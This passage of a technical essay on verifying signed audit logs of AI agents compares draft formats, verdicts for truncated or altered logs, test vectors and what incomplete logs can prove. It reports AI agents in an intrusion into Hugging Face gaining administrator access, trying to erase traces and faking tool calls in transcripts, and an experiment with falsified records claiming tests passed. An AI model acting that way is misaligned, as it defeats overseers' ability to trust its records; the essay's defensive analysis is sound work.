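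Omitting a field and setting it to null also produce different bytes. Entry 0 has no previous hash, so a recorder could leave that field out or write it as null. Nora Foundation's *Conformance Testing* describes the same ambiguity in an instruction to remove a record's seal before hashing. One programmer deletes the field, another sets it to null, and their hashes differ. Sahu and Msebenzi both require fields with no value to be left out.

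### Three ways to bind the entries together

The two drafts compute the hash that goes into the next entry differently:

$$h_i = H(\text{line}_i) \quad \text{(Sahu)}, \qquad h_i = H(\text{JCS}(\text{entry}_i \text{ without its signature})) \quad \text{(Msebenzi)}.$$

Sahu's link covers every byte of the line except the final newline, including the signature and any field that the verifier doesn't recognize. The verifier can check the link without rebuilding anything, so two programs with different rules for sorting or number formats will still get the same result. But harmless reformatting breaks the chain. A program that converts the log to Windows line endings adds an invisible character to each line. The entries still parse and every signature passes, but every link fails. A database that stores the JSON and writes it out with different spacing would have the same effect.

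Msebenzi's link survives both of these accidents because it depends on the content, not the layout. It also stays valid if someone writes the signature differently, because the hash leaves the signature out. That draft stores the 64-byte signature as 86 characters of text, which have room for four extra bits. A lenient decoder ignores those bits, so sixteen different strings can represent one signature. Sahu instead allows only one way to write each signature.

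The drawback of Msebenzi's method is that the links and signatures depend on the same canonicalization code. A bug in that code can make an untampered log fail everywhere at once, and the pattern of failures won't help the investigator find the cause.

*chain* has no links between events. The record contains the exact canonical bytes of each event and a signed checkpoint with the log's name, the number of events and the Merkle root. The verifier:

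1. checks the checkpoint's signature against the keyring
2. compares the number of events with the signed number
3. decodes each event, encodes it again and confirms that the bytes are identical, while checking that the sequence numbers increase
4. hashes the events into a tree and compares the root with the signed one.

Re-encoding removes parsing ambiguities, because any event with a second possible reading fails the comparison. The software that produces the log has to sign only once per checkpoint and can extract a proof for a single event without disclosing the others.

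A wrong root does not show which event changed. If someone altered the fifth of six events and encoded it correctly, the verifier would detect only that the events do not match the root. The first four have no individual signatures, so the verifier could not authenticate them without an earlier signed checkpoint. If every entry is signed, the verifier can still authenticate the first four when the fifth is damaged. An operator who wants partial logs to remain useful should therefore sign each entry or sign checkpoints often. The *chain* documentation describes version 0.1.2, from July 2026, and the latest version of the surrounding software no longer includes the package.

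### Failure at a position, or one of three verdicts

Sahu requires a verifier to report each failure and its position in the log. The verifier may not silently skip a bad line or report overall success if any line failed. This includes lines that don't parse, since the format should expose any unsigned or unreadable line that someone has inserted. The verifier keeps checking the remaining lines after a failure, so an investigator receives a list of failures rather than only the first.

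Msebenzi's verifier stops at the first failure and returns one of three verdicts. VALID means every check passed. INVALID means the verifier found a key and the log failed against it, for example because the signature was wrong or the caller had not pinned that key. UNVERIFIABLE means the verifier could not complete its work. The command must signal failure for both INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE, but the verifier must report them as separate verdicts.

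If the signature is wrong, an auditor should preserve the file and ask who had access to it. If the operator's key server is down, she should try again in an hour. A verifier that reported both as "failed" could cause a false accusation whenever the network failed, and after a few of those, staff might ignore a real forgery.

*waxseal*, an audit-log library for agents, describes how such false alarms happen. A production system added fields to the data it hashed without changing the version label, and every old record then failed verification as if someone had tampered with it. *waxseal* now reports a record as unverifiable if it doesn't recognize the record's version, and uses a different exit code from the one for a broken chain. (An exit code is the number a command returns when it ends; by convention, 0 means success.)

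Msebenzi's reason for keeping the verdicts apart is sound, but the draft oddly classifies both a wrong sequence number and a broken link as UNVERIFIABLE. If the employee deletes entry 4, the auditor gets the same verdict as when the key server is down, which is the confusion the draft is meant to prevent.

The verdict on an edited entry depends on whether the editor also corrects the hash. If someone changes the tool's name in entry 4 but leaves the hash alone, the verifier recomputes the hash of the request, finds a mismatch and returns UNVERIFIABLE before it reaches the signature. If they correct the hash too, which requires no key, the verifier goes on to check the signature and returns INVALID. The draft allows a program to give a more detailed result alongside the verdict, and its reference software labels broken links and altered content "tampered".

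A better dividing line between REJECTED and NOT CHECKED is whether the fault lies in the log or in what the verifier has available. A broken link contradicts the log's contents, and no additional key or software will repair it, so the procedure above rejects the log. NOT CHECKED covers a missing key, an unknown version, an unusable checkpoint and an empty file. A genuine log signed with a new key that the caller has not yet pinned will be REJECTED, because the verifier cannot distinguish it from a forgery.

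An intruder who edits an entry could also change its version label to one that nobody uses, and the verifier would then return NOT CHECKED instead of REJECTED. The intruder gains little from this if neither answer counts as success. Still, an auditor should not leave a log in that state indefinitely, and can ask the operator which versions the recorder has ever written.

### An answer for a valid prefix

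Neither draft defines a separate answer for a log that passes every check but stops early. Sahu's procedure would report no failures for the first four entries of run-0417, and Msebenzi's could return VALID. *chain* never reports a partly valid stream as valid, but it doesn't return the valid part either.

The closest match is The Aither World's *awdit*, a small Python package that records the log's length and latest hash in a separate file called an anchor. If the chain is sound but shorter than the recorded length, the package reports TRUNCATED and the number of missing entries. It has other labels for altered and reordered records. Without an anchor, it gives a warning that does not count as a pass, because the log might have been longer. Its exit codes are 0 for verified, 1 for a real problem and 2 for "could not judge", so a script that reads only the code probably can't distinguish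 a truncated log from an altered one. The package's documentation describes no signing keys and acknowledges that anyone who can edit both the log and the anchor can defeat the check.

Other tools handle completeness separately from the main result. Halo-record, Kuan's logging package, checks the hash chain with one command and completeness with another, so a user who runs only the first can get a success code for a shortened log. *waxseal* reports the number of entries it failed to write separately from the state of the chain, and it distinguishes "none" from "not measured". That helps with lost writes, but its basic check does not examine the end of the log, so the four-entry file would presumably return 0. The verifier in *audit log.rs*, written for a storage server's access log, returns the total number of lines, the number that passed and the position of the first break. A verifier for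 agents' logs could easily do the same.

The procedure above has four outcomes:

- **Valid and complete** (exit code 0): every entry passed, the last one closes the log, and no outside checkpoint contradicts it.
- **Valid prefix only** (exit code 3): every entry passed, but nothing authenticates the last one as the end.
- **Rejected** (exit code 1): the log contradicts itself, the caller's expected values or an outside checkpoint.
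- **Could not be checked** (exit code 2): the verifier lacked something it needed.

The exit codes are arbitrary, except that only a valid and complete log may return 0, because programs usually read only the exit code. Suppose a nightly job copies finished logs from the recorder to an archive, verifies each copy and deletes the original if the verifier returns 0. If the network fails after entry 3 of run-0417, the copy is a valid prefix even though nobody has attacked the log. A success code would cause the job to delete the only record of the table deletion.

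A success code for prefixes would also make the other checks easy to evade. Suppose the employee edits entry 4 and learns that the verifier rejects the file there. She can delete entries 4 and 5, leaving a valid prefix. In general, anyone who can delete the end of a file can turn a rejection at entry $i \ge 1$ into a valid prefix of $i$ entries.

Some agents run for months, and their logs have no closing entry until the end. If a monitoring system raised an alarm for every prefix, its users would soon ignore it. For such logs, the caller should set `require_complete` to false and test explicitly for exit code 3. Anyone reading the script can then see that its author chose to accept an unfinished log.

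### The outcomes for run-0417

The table applies the procedure to seven versions of the example. The last two columns show the result each draft's procedure would return if the recorder had used that draft's format and the caller had pinned the right key. In the damaged version, a disk fault has made entry 4 unreadable. In the last version, the auditor has pinned only a thumbprint, the log does not contain the key, and the operator's website is down.

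| Version supplied as run-0417 | Outcome | Entries that passed | Sahu | Msebenzi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Valid and complete | 0–5 | No failures | VALID |
| Entry 4 edited | Rejected at 4: signature | 0–3 | Failures at 4 and 5 | UNVERIFIABLE or INVALID |
| Re-signed with the employee's key | Rejected at 0: key | None | Failure at every entry | INVALID |
| Log of run-0416 substituted | Rejected at 0: stream | None | No failures | VALID |
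| Cut after entry 3 | Valid prefix only | 0–3 | No failures | VALID, if the file has no checkpoint |
| Damaged at entry 4 | Rejected at 4: parsing | 0–3 | Failure at 4 | UNVERIFIABLE |
| Key unavailable | Could not be checked | None | Not defined | UNVERIFIABLE |

The edited, shortened and damaged versions have different outcomes, but the same four entries pass in each, so the investigator has the same authenticated entries to work with. She also learns from a rejection that something is wrong at entry 4, which the shortened file doesn't show.

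A crash can leave an incomplete entry at the end of a file, and the verifier will reject the file at that point. An investigator can remove the fragment from a working copy and verify the rest as a prefix. The verifier should not do this automatically, since the fragment might be evidence of how the log ended.

If the caller had an outside checkpoint with a count of 5, the verifier would still return a valid prefix for the shortened version, but it could also report that at least one entry is missing.

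### Testing the verifier with published logs

A faulty verifier can appear to work for years if it is given only valid logs. Test vectors are published inputs, each with the answer that a correct program must give. They have to include inputs that the program must reject, because a verifier that accepted everything would pass any test that contained only valid logs.

Sahu publishes three test vectors: a single signed record, a record linked to it, and the same pair with the user name altered. The verifier must report both a bad signature and a broken link in the altered pair. None of the vectors contains a log that someone has re-signed with another key, so a verifier that skipped the comparison with the pinned key would still pass all three.

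The draft also publishes the private key that signed its test vectors, which is the byte 01 repeated 32 times. Ed25519 always produces the same signature for the same key and message, so a programmer writing a recorder can sign the test records and compare the result with the vectors byte for byte. Nobody may use the key for real logs, since it is public.

Msebenzi's collection has six vectors, five valid and one invalid. The valid ones include permitted and denied actions, a chain of two records, and arguments whose names are out of order. In the invalid one, someone has altered an action after the recorder signed it. Msebenzi points out that the request hash and the signature each catch this change independently, and accepts a rejection for either reason.

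A verifier with only one of those checks would still reject the altered record, so the test is weaker than it looks. The two-record chain is meant to catch verifiers that ignore links, but it is valid, so they would accept it too. A program that checked only signatures could return the right verdict on all six. The collection needs a log with a missing middle record, in which every signature is valid but the link is broken. Msebenzi does keep a second set of tests for canonicalization, chain structure and strict parsing, and an independent author's JCS program has confirmed its canonical bytes.

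Provetrail's *conformance* (2026), the test suite that accompanies *chain*, is more demanding. It pairs every bad artifact with the exact failure code the verifier must return, such as the code for a duplicate name or a mismatched root. The suite covers the structure of events, then signed checkpoints, then whole runs and proofs. A final group contains records that are cryptographically sound but inconsistent in meaning, such as an action logged as both refused and completed. Requiring exact codes exposes a verifier that rejects a log for the wrong reason. But if an artifact has two faults, every implementation must check for them in the same order to return the same code, so it seems best to give each bad artifact a single fault.

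Test vectors are especially useful for canonical bytes, where written rules leave room for error. Nora Foundation uses more than 286,000 canonicalization vectors and treats the test suite, rather than the prose, as the authoritative definition of correct behaviour. This settles disputes quickly, but a mistake in the suite then becomes part of the standard. korg provides its verifier for agents' logs in Rust, Python and JavaScript and tests all three versions for conformance, which should reveal differences between the languages' parsers. Agreement between programs by the same developers is weaker evidence than agreement between programs by independent developers, who are less likely to share a misunderstanding. Msebenzi acknowledges that no two independent programs have yet produced identical signed records in that format.

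Each row of the run-0417 table could serve as a test vector if it included the caller's inputs as well as the file. Some of the best tests use the same file twice with different inputs. For example, the log of run-0416 must fail when the caller expects "run-0417" and pass when the caller expects "run-0416". A verifier that took the expected name from the file would wrongly pass the log in the first case too.

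The Aither World applies this idea to truncation. Its tests cut the end off a log, remove the anchor file and confirm that the hash chain alone shows no fault. This shows that the package needs the anchor to detect truncation. A test suite for signed logs should include the four-entry version of run-0417 with no checkpoint and require the answer "valid prefix only". A verifier that returns either success or rejection would then fail the test.

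## What can an investigator conclude from a valid but incomplete log?

Suppose the verifier returns "valid prefix only" for run-0417 because the file stops after entry 3. Unless someone has stolen the key, the investigator has four entries that the recorder signed, but she may never see the rest. Those four entries are good evidence for only some statements about the run. What else she can learn depends on how the log broke off and what the recorder had signed by then.

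### Three kinds of unfinished log

A log can be intact but have no authenticated end. All four lines are whole and pass every check, but no closing entry or checkpoint marks entry 3 as the last. The run may still be in progress, the recorder may have crashed between two entries, or someone may have deleted the later entries.

A log can also end in a half-written line. If the power fails while the recorder is writing entry 4, the file may contain four whole lines and then a fragment like this:

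```
{"stream":"run-0417","seq":4,"tool":"delete ta
```

This fragment of a log line is only a reason to check the database's own log, not proof that the agent was deleting a table. The signature comes at the end of the line, as it does in Sahu's test records, so the fragment is unsigned and anyone with write access to the file could have typed it. If only the closing brace is missing, the investigator can add it to a working copy and check the signature. A valid signature authenticates the entry no matter who repaired the line, because the verifier rebuilds the canonical bytes from the fields.

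After a crash, the recorder has to move any half-written final entry out of the way before it continues. Otherwise the next entry will join it on the same line and both will be unreadable. *events*, the Go package that logs work sessions, has a function named RecoverTrailingPartial, separate from its Verify function. The documentation doesn't explain it, but the name suggests that it repairs these partial entries, which an ordinary check would presumably leave alone.

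The remaining possibility is damage in the middle of a file. Suppose entry 4 is unreadable but entry 5 is intact. The entries before the damage pass as usual. Sahu instructs the verifier to disregard later previous-hash values once a line fails to parse, but the signature on entry 5 can still be useful. It covers the copy of $h_4$ inside entry 5 and doesn't depend on the bytes of entry 4 in the file. If it is valid, the recorder signed a closing entry numbered 5 for run-0417, so the log should have had six entries, of which exactly one is unreadable. If a copy of entry 4 later turns up in a backup, the investigator can hash it and compare the result with $h_4$.

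The investigator can't yet confirm that entry 5 follows her copy of entry 3, because the only link between them ran through the missing entry 4. If the recorder had signed two histories of the run, entry 5 might belong to the other history. She should therefore list it separately from the prefix.

### Which designs leave a prefix that someone can check

Suppose entries 0 to 3 survive and entries 4 and 5 are lost. The investigator has the same four entries under each design in the table, but under some designs she can't authenticate them.

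| What the recorder signs or tags | Entries she can authenticate |
|---|---|
| Every entry | 0–3 |
| A checkpoint after entry 2 and another at the end | 0–2 |
| The finished log, once | None |
| A single running tag for the whole log | None |

With intermediate checkpoints, the bytes of entry 3 survive, but no surviving signature covers them. If the recorder signs a checkpoint every $m$ entries, a crash can leave up to $m-1$ such entries.

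A single signature over the finished log is no help after a crash, because the recorder never made it. If the run finished but two of its six entries were lost later, the signature exists, but the remaining four don't reproduce the signed value. One of the recorders in *chain* works this way, holding the whole run in memory and signing it when the program seals the stream. It won't seal a stream if it failed to record even one event. A sealed record therefore contains the full sequence, but one bad event in ten thousand can leave the other 9,999 unsigned. The package's other recorder signs checkpoints as the log grows, so it seems a better choice for an agent that might crash.

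With a Merkle tree, the investigator can authenticate the four entries if one more hash survives. As in the consistency proof, the signed root is $R_6 = H(R_4, H(a_4, a_5))$, and she can compute $R_4$ from the entries she has. If she can get the 32-byte value $H(a_4, a_5)$, she can hash the two together and compare the result with the signed root. A match authenticates all four entries, and the signed count of six shows that two are missing. She can even accept the value from the operator she is investigating, because a false one would produce the right root only through a hash collision. The checkpointing recorder in *chain* stores the tree's hashes apart from the events, so the hashes may survive even if the events are lost.

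The running tag in the table is Ma and Tsudik's design, in which the recorder erases each old tag so that an intruder can't pass off a shortened log as complete. But when the final tag doesn't match the four surviving entries, the investigator has no earlier tag to check them against and can't tell which of them are genuine. An operator who wants to detect a shortened log and still be able to verify the surviving entries can sign every entry and send checkpoints to a witness.

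### What entries 0 to 3 do and do not support

Let $L$ be all the entries the recorder signed for run-0417, and let $P$ be the prefix the investigator has. Every entry in $P$ is also in $L$. For any property $A$, such as "records an email",

$$\exists e \in P : A(e) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists e \in L : A(e),$$

$$\forall e \in P : \neg A(e) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \forall e \in L : \neg A(e).$$

An investigator who finds an entry with a given property in the prefix can conclude that the full log contains such an entry, whatever the recorder wrote later. Finding none doesn't rule one out, because it could come after the cut.

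| Statement | Do entries 0 to 3 support it? |
|---|---|
| The recorder signed an entry recording that the agent sent an email | Yes, entry 3 |
| The recorder logged the database query before the email | Yes, entries 2 and 3 |
| The agent sent only one email | No, a later entry could record another |
| The email was the agent's last action | No, nothing authenticates entry 3 as the end |
| The agent did not delete a table | No, a later entry could record a deletion |

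The full log of run-0417 contains a single email, so the third statement happens to agree with it, but the last two are false. An investigator who has only the prefix cannot know this, and she has no more reason to believe the statement about the single email than the one about the table.

The investigator can establish what is absent from the part of the log she has. That part is a prefix with no gaps, so she can state that the recorder logged no deletion before the email. This kind of statement can be enough to show a violation. Suppose the operator requires the recorder to log a manager's approval before the agent sends any email. The email is entry 3, and entries 0 to 2 contain no approval, so the log breaks the rule whatever the later entries contain. A manager may have approved the email without the recorder logging it, but that is a question of coverage, which even a complete log cannot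 settle.

An automated rule check can give a different result on a prefix than on the full log. A function in *chain* enforces two rules about permission: every completed call must have an earlier entry admitting it, and no refused call may also complete. If a prefix breaks either rule, so does the full log, but later entries may break a rule that the prefix obeys. Another function requires every claimed success to name a check that passed and that the recorder logged in the same run. The documented rule doesn't require the check to come before the claim, so a prefix that ends between the claim and the check can fail even though the full log would pass.

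The harmless appearance of the surviving entries is no reassurance either, because whoever shortened the log may have chosen where it ends.

### An action that started but has no recorded result

The recorder in run-0417 writes one entry for each action, after the result arrives. If the database deletes the table and the recorder crashes before writing entry 4, the log contains no trace of the deletion. Sahu's format encourages the same practice because every record must include whether the action succeeded, which can't be determined until the action ends.

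*chain* instead defines separate events for the start of an action, its end, and the system's refusal to run it. A shared call identifier links the events for each action. Suppose run-0417 used these events and its log stopped just after the start event for the table deletion. The investigator can report that the agent attempted the deletion and that the outcome is unknown. The database may have deleted the table before the crash, or it may have rejected the request. Even the attempt is an inference, because the recorder writes the start event before the action runs and could have crashed before the request went out.

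Any summary should have a separate category for calls whose outcome is unknown. If a program counts every call without a recorded success as a failure, it will report a table deletion with no recorded result as failed, and readers may assume the table still exists.

Retries can make the log more informative. If the agent restarts and tries the deletion again, and the second attempt fails with the error "no such table", this suggests that the first attempt worked. An investigator might miss this if the log didn't give the two attempts different call identifiers. The database's own log would be the best place to confirm it.

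A reader can misread a recorded success by mistaking what succeeded. The first test record in Sahu's draft concerns publishing a software package and has the value "true" for success. But its action type is a decision by the permission system, so the success presumably refers to making that decision. The second record, 12 seconds later, shows that a user approved the action. Neither record shows that anyone published the package. If someone cut the log after the first record, a hasty reader could report that the package was published, based on an entry made before the user approved it.

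### A separate mode for inspection

An ordinary program that checks a log needs a yes or an error, but an investigator needs everything the verifier managed to authenticate. The verifier can offer this as a separate inspection command. For the version of run-0417 with a damaged entry 4, its output might look like this:

```
file as received:     SHA-256 of the whole file
checked against:      pinned key, "run-0417", no checkpoint
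authenticated:        entries 0 to 3
last good position:   3
stopped because:      entry 4 does not parse
isolated entries:     5 (valid signature, not linked to entry 3)
unverified bytes:     line 5 of the file, saved separately
complete:             no
```

The first two lines let another investigator repeat the check. With the same file, software and expected values, she should get the same result.

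The command should save the unverified bytes in a separate file and keep them out of the list of entries. If a log viewer showed them alongside verified entries, a forged line could appear directly below a genuine email, and a small warning symbol might be the only difference. *chain* applies a similar rule to checkpoints. A signed checkpoint comes with a readable copy of its contents for convenience, but the checking function returns only the values from the signed data.

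An inspection result must never satisfy a check that requires a complete log. Programmers can enforce this by giving inspection results and complete logs different types. A function that searches for an email can accept either type, because a prefix is enough to find one. A function that certifies that the recorder logged no deletion should accept only a complete log, and in many languages the compiler will then reject any program that passes an inspection result to that function. Even if the inspected log has a proper ending, the caller should have to run the ordinary verification to establish that the log is complete. The inspection command should also never return exit code 0, which the verifier reserves for complete logs.

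### Wording the finding

An investigator who has entries 0 to 3 and no outside checkpoint could write:

The file supplied as the log of run-0417 contains four entries, numbered 0 to 3, all signed with the recorder's key, which we obtained before the run. Entry 3 records that the agent sent an email and that the mail server accepted it. The file has no closing entry, and we had no outside record of the log's length. We therefore do not know whether the recorder signed more entries, or what the agent did after sending the email.

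This finding specifies the file, the range of entries and the source of the key, and cites the entry that records the email. It also gives the reason the investigator can't conclude more, so a reader knows what additional evidence to ask for.

A misleading version would be:

> The signed log of run-0417 passed cryptographic verification. It shows that the agent read a configuration file, queried the database and sent one email. It contains no record of a table deletion.

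This wording is misleading, though almost all of it is defensible. The four entries did pass, and the file has no record of a deletion, but "the signed log" implies the whole log, so a reader will take the last sentence to mean that the agent deleted nothing. The phrase "passed cryptographic verification" gives the reader more reason to trust that conclusion, even though the signature doesn't cover it. Replacing the last sentence with "entries 0 to 3 contain no record of a table deletion, and we do not know whether there were later entries" would fix most of the problem.

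### The partial records of the Hugging Face intrusion

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Several groups investigated, each with only part of the record. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) combined the company's platform logs with logs the agents had left on an outside machine (summary reproduced in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined material that OpenAI provided. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* covers files that the agents stored in two public repositories.

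| Record | What survived | Limits the investigators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on the outside machine | About 17,600 actions, with the help of platform logs | Hugging Face retrieved only some of these logs |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also used other channels |
| Transcripts of single agents | About 1,300 | Most lack a small part, and an unknown share stop early |
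| Files in the two repositories | 510 of 544 | Uploads cover under 9 of about 108 hours |

Signatures seem to have played no part. To judge whether anyone altered the records, Wijk and colleagues rely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted and on their own searches for edits and deletions. They mention no signature that they could check, and neither does Hugging Face in its summary of its sources.

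Hugging Face's description of its evidence became more cautious over time. On July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had analyzed the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Eleven days later, the timeline's summary referred to about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". Both phrases may describe much the same data, but only the later one indicates that there may have been more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly dates the "first recovered action" to 02:28 UTC on July 9, so an earlier action could have gone unrecovered.

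The transcripts were in some ways harder to use than a verified prefix. The isolated containers in which the agents ran sometimes reset, which could erase recent activity and leave a gap before the end of a transcript. The investigators therefore couldn't always conclude that an agent hadn't done something, even during the period its transcript covered. Many agents' transcripts also stopped at about the same time early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues write that they don't know why. If every run that finished normally had added a signed closing entry to its log, they could have counted the runs that finished and the transcripts that broke off.

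To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The method is sound, but it can't count activity that left no message.

A figure like this is more useful for ruling out common behaviour than for ruling out a single event. Suppose the records contain a fraction $c$ of all actions, and a search finds a relevant action with probability $d$ if the records contain it. If the agents did something $n$ times and the gaps fall at random, the chance of finding no instance is

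$$(1 - cd)^n.$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.8$, the investigators would miss a single event 28 percent of the time, but would miss every one of ten events only about three times in a million. The formula fails if agents remove records selectively, and Wijk and colleagues found that many wanted to. It also doesn't help with a log that someone has cut short, because $c$ is zero for every event after the cut.

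The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They judged it unlikely that anyone had materially altered their copy, but they could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. If an outside party had received a checkpoint on July 13, the investigators could have tested whether anyone had changed the earlier messages since then.

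They also attribute to OpenAI the facts they couldn't check themselves, with phrases such as "OpenAI stated". About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they warn that they might have missed more careful ones. A signature on those transcripts would have authenticated the fake commands along with the real ones.

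OpenAI's own technical report sometimes separates positive findings from negative ones. OpenAI confirmed that agents had substituted a software image in one of its internal caches, but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". To judge the second finding, a reader would need to know which logs would have recorded such use and whether those logs were complete. In the report's introduction, OpenAI states without qualification that the activity had no impact on its customer data. That may well be true, but it is a claim about everything the agents did, so establishing it requires complete records of access to that data.

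Hugging Face made a similar claim when it wrote that five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. It recovered only some of the agents' logs, so those logs can't show that the agents accessed nothing else. The claim depends on the company's own platform logs, which could have recorded access by any agent, including those whose logs are lost.

Confirming that something had happened required much less evidence. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and reported that it had found the same outside account in its investigation. Neither company had a full record, but the matching details were enough to connect the two incidents.

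New evidence kept appearing after the official reports. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, used only public information and claims to have found many previously unknown behaviours, including agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. After such a discovery, the wording "we found no sign of this in the transcripts we reviewed" in an August report would still be accurate, but "the agents did not do this" would need a correction.

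## What can a complete and valid log still leave out?

Suppose the agent in run-0417 sent a second email right after entry 3, with the database rows attached, to an outside address, and the recorder wrote no entry for it. The auditor has all six entries, including the closing entry, and a witness's checkpoint with a count of 6. The verifier correctly returns "valid and complete" because every signed entry is there. The sequence numbers have no gap because the recorder assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

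The omission can be accidental, because a recorder attached to the agent's email tool will miss a message that the agent sends from a script. The six signed entries would be the same if the operator had configured the recorder to skip the email, so the auditor can't tell from them why the email is missing.

### Falsifying a record while the agent runs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would detect this kind of fault. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites this experiment, which used 28 planted faults. The researchers modified the runtime of aider, a coding assistant, so that it falsified its own record during a run. In 14 runs it omitted the model's first reply. In the other 14 it added a final paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs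 because the runtime had computed it over the falsified record.

The outside log came from a proxy between the runtime and the model, which copied every request and reply, and a monitor, which logged every process that started and every file that changed. One program searched for text that the proxy had copied but the record lacked, and found the 14 missing replies. Another searched for text in the record that the proxy had never copied, and found the 14 added paragraphs. Neither program reported anything on 28 untouched aider records.

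The researchers acknowledge that this was their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed all the matching rules before running three coding agents on another company's model. The programs detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

These results apply only partly to the second email in run-0417. Both programs compare the record with the model's traffic. If the model requested the email in a tool call, the proxy would have a copy of the request, and the comparison would reveal the omission. If a script sent the email, the monitor would log the script's process, but neither program checks processes against the record.

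Dai and colleagues also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requests several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs in the harder test. The rejected calls presumably never ran, but an investigator may still want to know that the agent attempted them.

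Reading the record carefully doesn't help much in detecting a missing reply. The researchers asked two language models whether each aider record was a faithful account of the run. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did better on the invented paragraph because it mentioned a test run that appeared nowhere else in the record, while a missing reply leaves no such inconsistency.

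Operators can't expect existing software to solve this. In an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Language models did the audit by reading source code. No human rechecked this particular finding, but a model from another vendor also found none.

### Two histories with the same records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why better cryptography would not have changed the result. The paper considers claims that every action of some kind met a policy, such as "a manager approved every email the agent sent in run-0417". An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

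- **Contradicted**: the records establish that the agent took an action that broke the policy.
- **Supported**: the records show that every relevant action was captured, and each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable**: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the auditor can return "contradicted" only if the log of approvals is complete for that period. In one of the paper's examples, a storage migration destroyed an hour of that log. No surviving record shows an approval for an email from that hour, but the lost part of the log may have contained one, so the auditor returns "undecidable".

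The proof assumes that the operator writes and signs its own records and may leave actions out. It also assumes that independent parties, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Now consider two possible histories of run-0417. In $w_1$, the agent sent only the email in entry 3, which a manager had approved. In $w_2$, it also sent the second email, which nobody approved, and the recorder left it out. Write $R(w)$ for the records the auditor receives and $V$ for the rule. The records are identical, so the verdicts must be too:

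$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2)).$$

"Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both.

In any history where the claim is true, adding one unapproved email that the recorder omits makes the claim false but leaves the records unchanged. A sound rule that uses only the operator's records can therefore never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and witnessed checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the recorder wrote.

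An independent record helps only if the violating action would have appeared in it. The mail gateway's log can expose an email missing from the agent's log, but not an upload of the same data to a website. To support a claim about all outside communication, the auditor would also need evidence that the agent had no other way to communicate externally.

### One receipt for every tool call

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that seems to offer full coverage. Its runtime executes each tool call and issues a receipt containing hashes of the input and output. A message authentication code protects the receipt, and the model doesn't have the key. Basu lists completeness among the receipts' properties because the runtime generates exactly one per tool call.

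That describes how the runtime should behave, and the receipts cannot confirm that it did. The paper's receipts have no sequence number or hash of the previous receipt, so deleting one, or never issuing it, leaves no visible gap in the log.

Basu also says that the system detects "omitted calls", meaning calls that have a receipt but that the agent failed to cite in its answer to the user. The benchmark has 1,800 scenarios, two-thirds of which contain one of six kinds of false statement by an agent. NabaOS caught 94 percent of the references to tool calls that never happened. None of the six kinds involves a tool call that ran without a receipt, so the benchmark provides no evidence about coverage.

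The paper later concedes the point for agents that carry out long web tasks on their own. The runtime may not control such an agent's tool calls, and then it can't issue receipts for them. NabaOS falls back on indirect checks, such as fetching every web page the agent cites. This can expose an invented citation, but not an email that the agent sent but never mentioned. The receipts are better suited to their main purpose of showing users whether an agent's answer matches what its tools returned.

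### Can a log contain actions that never happened?

The proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that the operator and its agent may omit actions but never record one that did not happen. This assumption does not hold for all agents. The paragraph planted in aider's record described a test run that never happened, and some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

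If the operator alone controls the log, dropping the assumption still does not justify "supported". The operator could then also have invented entries, so even more histories would fit the same six entries.

Contradicting a claim becomes harder, however, if the recorder can invent actions. The paper proves that one recorded action without an approval is enough to contradict a claim that every action had one, provided the approval log is complete. But the entry might describe an email that nobody sent, and a key thief could frame the operator this way. The earlier conclusion that entry 4 alone could show a breach of a ban on deleting tables also assumes that the recorder doesn't invent actions, so an investigator should confirm the deletion in the database's own log.

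The assumption is more reasonable for some entries than for others. An operator has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, so an entry that damages the operator is fairly good evidence unless someone has stolen the key or broken into the recorder. It has much more reason to invent a manager's approval or a passed test. If an operator claims its agent tested every release before deploying it, the auditor should look for the test runs in a system that the agent and its recorder cannot write to.

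### Four emails and three log entries

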